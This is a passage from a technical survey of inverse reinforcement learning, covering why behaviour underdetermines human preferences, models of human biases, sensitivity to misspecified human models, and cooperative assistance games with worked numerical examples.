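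Even if the commuter is perfectly rational, their behaviour leaves the reward function partly ambiguous, but these pairs of planner and reward function differ on whether the commuter wants to arrive at all. Observing the commuter in other environments may not help, because an anti-rational planner with reward −R makes the same choices as a rational planner with reward R in every environment. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it fits the behaviour with any reward function.

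This ambiguity can lead a machine to choose badly. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes it lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. If the machine can't tell whether the commuter wants a short trip or a long one, either route might be wrong by 4 minutes. Tossing a coin loses 2 minutes on average whichever trip the commuter wants, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

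### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program for the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy.
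2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, so these are about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into one with the opposite reward function and nearly the same length. A program for the rational commuter maximises minus the travel time. A program for the anti-rational commuter minimises the travel time, which is if anything shorter to write.

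The argument assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the right answer as a single character, but they would have to know the answer already.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy records what each person pays, but a reasonable pair must also specify how much of each price is bias and why the bias is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgements and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This part of their argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

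The conjecture could be wrong if the brain really contains something like a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then contain them too, and the reasonable pair would be no more complex than the degenerate ones. But the indifferent pair and the pair with the opposite reward would still be about as simple as the reasonable one, because the first three steps don't depend on the conjecture.

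Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the greedy pair, which has to check every available action against the policy, but an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* points out that the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all the degenerate pairs above, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

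Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since a degenerate law that produces the same history from any starting point could also explain the history of a physical system. Physicists can reject such a law because they can measure different starting points and watch different histories follow. An observer usually can't measure a person's reward function separately from the person's behaviour. When the observer knows the reward, as in a game with a score, the same kind of test is possible.

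One could also examine how the person's brain reaches a decision. In the appendix's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Bob can win only if he has a pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and one could tell them apart by examining her decision procedure, which uses the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. But this requires knowing which parts of Alice's brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

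Even knowing an agent's full algorithm may not be enough to infer its preferences. In a blog post, *Humans have no values*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button, switches to a second when an outsider presses X, and switches back when the outsider presses X again. Although nothing else about the agent is hidden, it might like the first button, with X interfering, or like the second and need X to reach it, or like whichever button X has selected.

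People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One example, from Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions*, is that stated regret is accurate. If the smoker says they regret smoking, this assumption rules out the explanation that they smoke because they rationally want to. Behaviour can't justify the assumption, because a degenerate planner could produce the statement as easily as the smoking. People also sometimes lie about their regrets, or leave things out.

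### Writing the biases in

One way to supply normative assumptions is to specify which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for plans that people make and later abandon. They modelled the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23, so a person who plans to wait for the $110 will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

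Their main example has two hungry people, Alice and Beth. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way and eats there. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Suppose a donut is worth 4 and the café 9, the shop is four steps from home, and the café is two steps further. Each value is divided by one plus the number of steps remaining. From home, the donut is worth 4/5 = 0.8 and the café 9/7 = 1.29, so Alice sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 4 and the café only 9/3 = 3, so she goes in. Alice is "naive", because she didn't foresee this change. Beth is "sophisticated", because she knows the short path would end in a donut worth 0.8 and so prefers an eight-step path to the café, worth 9/9 = 1.

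An observer can run this calculation backwards. If Alice is naive and k = 1, the café must be worth more than 5.6, because otherwise she would have planned to eat a donut, and less than 12, because otherwise she would have walked on. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to infer the rewards, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner together, which replaces these strict limits with probabilities. Their model also allows for several explanations of the same behaviour. For example, if there is a closed noodle shop along Beth's path, she may have wanted noodles and not known that it was closed.

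Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way. They told 120 participants that the walker knew all the restaurants, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who were given no such background, wrote their own explanations. The model's three most plausible explanations matched theirs in each case, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

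In the last test, the walker ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the long path. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This near-even split is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the donuts, but it does count against the simple rule that a person prefers whatever they choose most often.

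The model's answer depends on treating the undiscounted rewards as the walker's real preferences and the impatience as a bias. Treating the impatience as part of what the walker wants would predict exactly the same walks. The comparison with human judges therefore tests whether people share the model's normative assumption, not whether it is true. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a standard other than human judgement.

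### Learning the biases from data

Specifying the wrong bias can be worse than specifying none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes the student is impatient, rather than too optimistic, might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine that relied on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

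Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. Theirs is a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated steps of planning. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network to fit known rewards and behaviour, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards. To get round Mindermann and Armstrong's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

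- **The observer knows the rewards for some tasks.** The method learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards for the others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The method first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner in simulation. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 grids for each type of person. The 12 types were an optimal planner and five biased planners, each with and without softmax noise. The table gives the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

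| Planner used for inference | Optimal person | Overconfident person | Softmax person | Average of 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87.3 | 87.5 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed softmax | 73.9 | 70.7 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 86.9 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 88.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
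| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 98.1 | 97.5 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Their results support that conclusion only for people whose choices weren't noisy. An exact planner with the wrong assumption scored 97.5% for the overconfident person, well above either learned version, but only 8.7% for the noisy softmax person.

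The network that had neither known rewards nor an optimal start demonstrates the 2018 theorem in practice. It predicted the optimal person's moves in new grids better than any other version, with 72.4% correct against 63.6% for the network that started as optimal, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

Shah later discussed the assumptions on a podcast with Daniel Filan. Filan suggested that experimenters could satisfy the assumption of known rewards, which may seem unrealistic, by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility and would rather win than not. Shah also explained that "plans in the same way" had no formal definition, and in practice meant using a single neural network for every task. By then Shah had come to think that softmax choice was a fairly reasonable default, because it gives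 every action some probability and better actions more. But it would still treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided the observer models the biases correctly. They simulated biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softmax gives noisy choices, raising the probability of good outcomes gives optimism, and cutting off the future after a few steps gives myopia.

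In one of their examples, a person on an icy grid can walk round a hole to a reward of 4. A smaller reward lies closer, and the observer wants to know whether it is worth 1 or 0. A rational person heads for the 4 in either case, so the observer learns nothing about the smaller reward from their path. A myopic person who plans only five steps ahead does worse, but goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so the observer can infer its value.

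Chan and colleagues measured how much a person's policy reveals about their reward function using mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the policy minus the uncertainty afterwards. A bias raises mutual information when it makes people with different rewards behave differently. They proved that in some problems a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while a softmax person's behaviour reveals it completely. For example, if the highway is always better than the back streets but by an unknown amount, only a softmax driver's choices reveal how much better it is.

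In small random MDPs, every bias except an exaggerated dislike of losses could improve inference at some strength, given enough data. Moderate optimism was the most informative bias, ahead of softmax noise. Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, which removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

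The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. If the person on the icy grid can see only the nearer reward, an observer who assumes softmax will infer from their path that the distant one can't be much better. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed softmax. These results come from simulations, partly because experimenters have no independent record of what real people want.

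### People who are still learning

A fixed bias can produce the same mistake repeatedly, but someone who is learning makes different mistakes over time. For example, a new subscriber to a film service may watch several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each film.

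They considered two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Formally,

T × R(best action) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T goes to zero as the number of choices T grows.

A softmax learner chooses actions by applying softmax to its current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards. The table shows when the observer can also drive its average error per step to zero. The results are the same whether the environment has one state or many.

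| Measure of the observer's error | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from choosing the best action under the inferred reward | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| Difference between the softmax policies for the inferred and true rewards | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in the value of any action | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

When the person is a no-regret learner, the observer predicts at each step a reward of 1 for the person's previous action and 0 for every other action. Acting on this prediction means copying the person one step late, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T) when there is one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

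In the impossibility proof, a subscriber watches only thrillers from the first day. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. Their regret is zero either way. Any prediction must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, no matter how long the observer watches.

A softmax learner avoids this problem by continuing to choose worse options some of the time. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each action and takes logarithms of the proportions. Suppose the person chooses evenly between two genres for the first 100 films, then learns that one is better by 1 point. With β = 1, they choose the better genre 73% of the time from then on. On average, the observer's estimate of the difference is 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices become a smaller share of the total.

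The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens if the person rarely chooses some of the options. The open conjectures propose bounds that would grow only with the square root of T. With a single state, the proved result already bounds the loss, because if every estimated reward is off by at most e, the action with the highest estimate has a true reward at most 2e below the best available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that finding the best action may not be very useful if the observer needs a reward function that works in a new environment.

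### When nobody is optimal

The last approach avoids any detailed model of how mistakes arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. For each demonstrator, they find all the reward functions under which the loss stays within that limit, then keep only those that satisfy every limit.

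Suppose three drivers pass the same three junctions. At each junction, one turning is better than the other by a minute, but the observer doesn't know which. Each driver takes the worse turning at a different junction and the better turning at the other two. There are eight possible combinations of better turnings. If the observer knows that no driver loses more than a minute in total, only the true combination fits the drivers' choices, even though every driver made a mistake.

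Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining set comes close to the reward functions that make the best policy optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally and the demonstrators' limits are small. They also prove that it can come close when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each seriously wrong reward function is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

They tested the second case in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured error by how much the truly best policy would lose under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of their method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of maximum entropy fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators did the wrong thing at any given portal and the method treated this as a preference.

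Even with correct limits, a constant reward function always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy assumed to be much worse, such as random movement. If nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on other data.

The limits strongly affect which combinations fit, and the observer can't infer them from behaviour. In the example of the three drivers, no combination fits if the observer sets the limit below one minute, but five of the eight fit if the limit is two minutes, including the one that is wrong about the better turning at every junction.

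## How wrong can the model of the person be before the inference fails?

The observer of the three drivers had to assume how much each driver might lose. Every behavioural model rests on assumptions of this kind, so some misspecification is unavoidable. Researchers at Oxford proved that a nearly correct model does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct reward function, while a group at Berkeley found that small errors did little harm in the cases they tested. Both can be right, because the two groups considered very different sets of possible reward functions.

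### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two functions to describe the problem. The function g turns the person's true reward function into their actual behaviour, and f is the observer's model of that process. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if f were correct. The model f is robust to g if every reward function the observer could settle on is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the observer would recover an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that the person never does anything f rules out.

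Two reward functions can be called "equivalent" if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows what each standard model requires of the person.

| Assumed model | To find the best policies | To rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The person takes all the best actions and no others | Impossible, except in a single choice between two actions |
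| Softmax on the optimal values | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person chooses by softmax, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The person maximises causal entropy, with any weight on entropy |

The softmax model tolerates by far the most error about how a person chooses. An observer who assumes it can still identify the best action if the person takes that action most often. Suppose a commuter takes the better of two roads on 60% of mornings, however much better it is. The observer will misjudge the size of the difference but will still pick the better road. A smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet the condition, because the action they take most often isn't the best one.

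### Small differences in behaviour

These results don't distinguish a slight error in the reward function from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions, after removing everything that doesn't affect how they rank policies, including scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank policies the same way and 1 if their rankings are opposite. A constant reward function is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward function that favours some policies over others. A model is ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one.

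For softmax and causal entropy, they found the exact condition for this. Whatever the person's true reward function, the person must behave just as the model predicts for some reward function at most ε away. For example, a driver who slightly overestimates every jam may act like a well-informed driver who dislikes jams slightly more. The driver's mistaken beliefs then do no more harm than a small mistake about the driver's tastes.

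A model can predict a person's behaviour closely and still lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a softmax commuter with β = 1 values the highway 0.02 points above the back streets, and so takes it on 50.5% of mornings. An observer who puts the share at 49.5% will conclude that the commuter prefers the back streets. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen under every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, which includes softmax and causal entropy. However small the permitted difference in behaviour, no such model can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions.

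This commuter would lose only 0.02 points by taking the wrong road, but the distance measure ignores scale and counts the mistake as a complete reversal. In a later version of the work, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they think are unlikely. They suggest requiring reward functions to have a minimum size. But the 2024 theorem still holds when every reward function has the same size, because shaping can make a reward function large without making any policy much better than another. A near-even split can also come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses very erratically, in which case the reversal matters.

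### A wrong discount factor

A person with a discount factor of 0.85 would prefer 1 unit of reward now to 3 units ten steps later, because the later reward is worth only 3 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.59 now. An observer who sees this choice but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that the later reward R satisfies R × 0.99¹⁰ ≤ 1, so R is at most about 1.11. If a machine relying on this estimate could give the person either 2 units or the later reward immediately, it would choose the 2 units, and the person would get 1 unit less than the later reward would have given them.

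Softmax gives a more definite but no more accurate answer. With β = 1, the person takes the immediate unit 60% of the time. The table shows what an observer who knows β and the value of the immediate unit would infer.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred later reward | Predicted share choosing 1 unit now, ten-step delay | Predicted share choosing 1 unit now, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (correct) | 3.00 | 60% | 24% |
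| 0.86 | 2.67 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 1.69 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 60% | 59% |

Here a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that this doesn't hold generally, though they had presumed a year earlier that it would. Their theorem applies to any model in which potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones, and to any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. An observer who ignored the behaviour and returned a constant reward function would have at least as good a guarantee.

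The proof relies on very large potentials, like the potential of 1,000 that added 10 spurious points when the discount factor was off by 0.01. If the discount factor is off by only 0.001, a potential of 10,000 adds the same 10 points.

### Wrong beliefs about the environment

The same limit of 0.5 applies if the observer has the transition probabilities even slightly wrong. This theorem covers any model whose predictions don't change under S′-redistribution (moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average), including all three standard ones.

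Suppose the observer believes that the commuter's highway is jammed on 20% of mornings, when the true figure is 21%. The commuter's real rewards, −10 for a clear highway and −40 for a jam, average −16 under the observer's belief. Rewards of 990 and −4,040 also average −16. At the true frequency, the real rewards average −16.3, but the other pair averages −66.3. A machine that had inferred the second pair and then learned the true frequency would send the commuter into the back streets, at −20, even though the highway is still the better road.

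Such rewards are implausible for a commuter. If every reward had to lie between −50 and 0, the error of one percentage point could change the highway's average by at most half a point. The theorems cover the worst case, so a single badly wrong reward function removes the guarantee, even if almost all the others are harmless. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid the problem, provided the set still contains the true one.

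### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a negative result. For any data set with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward parameters are far from those the observer infers. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. The observer's model is right except that people with one kind of preference give a billion times more weight than assumed to a tiny interval that contains the observed number. The interval can be so narrow that the overall probabilities hardly change.

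Real biases are unlikely to match the observer's data so neatly. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule out such cases, and proved that

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the person visits. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The proof assumes that a single set of reward parameters fits best, and that both the person and the model are "strongly log-concave". The second condition roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The bound is weak when the reward parameters have little effect on behaviour, because the constant c is then small.

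They also bounded the model error for particular biases. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the bound is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it is very loose. In the example above, an observer who assumes 0.86 instead of 0.85 has a model error below 0.001, but the bound is 5.7.

Skalse and Abate object that a unique best fit is rare in practice, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing how policies are ranked, and two reward functions with tiny values can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

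Their experiments avoid most of these difficulties because each has only one unknown number. In three grid worlds, the observer had to infer the value of a goal, given that a safer stop nearby was worth 1. The simulated person either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction or was short-sighted. In three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game. In all these tests, when the error in the model of the person was small, the error in the inferred number was also small.

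Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved. This is encouraging, but the final model was the imitation policy itself, and no real observer would have the true human policy.

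Larger errors in the model of the person can do more harm. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed the inference far more than differences between biases did.

### Mistaking the person's options

An observer who understands how someone chooses can still be wrong about which options they are choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

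Freedman and colleagues simulated a person crossing 20-by-20 grids that contained lava. The person showed an observer the best route from a random list of routes, and the observer inferred the penalties for lava and time while assuming a different list. The table gives the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with an observer who knew the right list. Each row covers 24 trials, with six pairs of lists in each of four grids.

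| Was the best route open to the person? | The observer's list, compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Some routes missing, others wrongly added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and is equally likely to have either one.

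The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. Suppose the person can choose only between two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the observer's list leaves out the other bad route and adds several short, safe ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst route available. The observer then infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact the person dislikes both.

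Freedman and colleagues suggest that the observer assume a long list of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. But this wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the observer's list is already too long. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The observer's list had just one route too many, and the regret was 0.666.

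### Good predictions, wrong motives

In a blog post about using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans collected everyday cases in which such errors would be hard to notice. Someone who takes a drug known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them.

In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes softmax choice is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person does it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to the initial estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

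Long-term plans also make inference harder because most records are short or incomplete. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Combining short records from many people doesn't solve this, because people doing different things may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one.

Even a complete record of behaviour may favour the wrong explanation. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the plan works, it may get two days wrong and score lower.

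### Which checks could find the error

Researchers often test a model on held-out data, meaning observations they didn't use to fit it. In the discounting example, this test can't show which of the five discount factors is right, because they all predict the same 60%, and more choices with a ten-step delay would never separate them. The test only compares predictions with behaviour, so it misses the mistake in how the model divides that behaviour between the person's rewards and their impatience.

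A better test changes the situation so that the competing explanations predict different behaviour. If the delay falls from ten steps to two, the correct model predicts that the person will take the immediate unit 24% of the time, and the model with 0.99 predicts 59%. A few dozen choices would usually distinguish the two models. For the person with the boring task, the observer could offer a shortcut to the goal and see whether they take it. Steinhardt and Evans also suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100.

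The observer can also check some assumptions directly, for example by asking the shopper which packs they noticed. If a person does something that wasn't on the assumed list of options, the list is certainly wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the machine fall back on a safe behaviour in that case. When a direct check is impossible, the observer can repeat the inference under a range of plausible assumptions. An observer who knew only that the discount factor was between 0.85 and 0.95 would learn that the later reward is worth between 0.99 and 3, and shouldn't rely on it being worth more than 2.

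Some mistaken models would pass all of these behavioural tests. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of new situations. They argue that standard IRL would miss Bob's true values even with data from an unlimited number of such situations. They mention a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, advice or a trial period, but consider turning it into a workable and safe algorithm an open problem.

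## What is gained when the person can teach, answer or correct?

Someone who wants a machine to understand them can help it learn. A driver can choose a trip that resolves uncertainty about their preferences, answer the navigation system's questions, or stop a self-driving car that has taken a bad turn. Standard IRL doesn't account for this help, because it assumes that people simply pursue their own rewards.

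### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described two problems with using IRL to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward function would start getting coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. Second, an efficient demonstration can leave out things the robot needs to learn. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

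Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The transition probabilities depend on both players' actions. The reward function, R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ), has a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. Both players know how probable each θ is at the start, but only the person sees its actual value. Both receive the same reward at every step. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, though neither is written into the rules.

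The best way to teach a robot can differ from the best way to do the task alone, as a small example shows. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. If the robot expects the person to act like this expert, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

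Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated grid, where the reward for a square depended on its closeness to several fixed points. A simulated person who knew the reward steered for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using a reward function it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The teaching version of the person chose the path that maximised

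θ·f(path) − η × |f_θ − f(path)|²,

where f(path) gives the path's feature counts, f_θ the feature counts the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ, and η the importance of teaching. In the example they show, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both areas of high reward.

The experiment used 500 random reward functions with three features and 500 with ten. In both cases, the robot lost significantly less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, and the reward function it inferred was closer to the true one. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately noisy. If the robot assumes the person acts perfectly, many reward functions predict the same path, so the teacher can't show it which one is right.

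This simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. Computing the best pair of strategies also assumes that the two players can agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The computation is hard because the robot has to plan while uncertain about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and they no longer had to assume that the person is rational. Teaching also appeared in their solutions to larger games.

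### One formula for many kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options. If C is the set, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

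This is softmax choice again, and Bayes' theorem turns it into probabilities for reward functions. To use it, someone has to specify the options and what each stands for.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | That path |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
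| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | The robot's path, or the path the person had expected |
| Written reward function | Every reward function they could have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

Suppose a robot is bringing its owner a cup of tea, which is worth 10 to the owner on arrival. Each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses a rug, while the way round takes six. Crossing the rug subtracts a further 0, 4 or 20, and the robot considers these equally likely. The owner might choose the way round when shown both routes, or might switch the robot off as it sets out on the direct one. With β = 1, the robot would draw different conclusions about the rug from these two choices.

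| Cost of crossing the rug | Before | After the owner picks the way round | After the owner switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 50% | 89% |

The comparison suggests that crossing the rug carries some penalty, but it barely helps distinguish a penalty of 4 from one of 20, since the way round is better in both cases. Switching the robot off means going without tea. If the penalty were 4, the direct route would still be worth 2 overall, so an owner who switches the robot off rather than let it cross probably has a much stronger objection.

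If the robot receives several pieces of evidence, it can multiply their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues found in experiments that demonstrations were the most informative evidence at first, and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give, and that this choice is evidence too. If an owner switches the robot off when they could have nudged it off the rug, the robot can learn more about their preferences from the fact that they chose the switch.

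All of this depends on having the right set of options. If the owner switched the robot off because the phone rang, the 89% is meaningless. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

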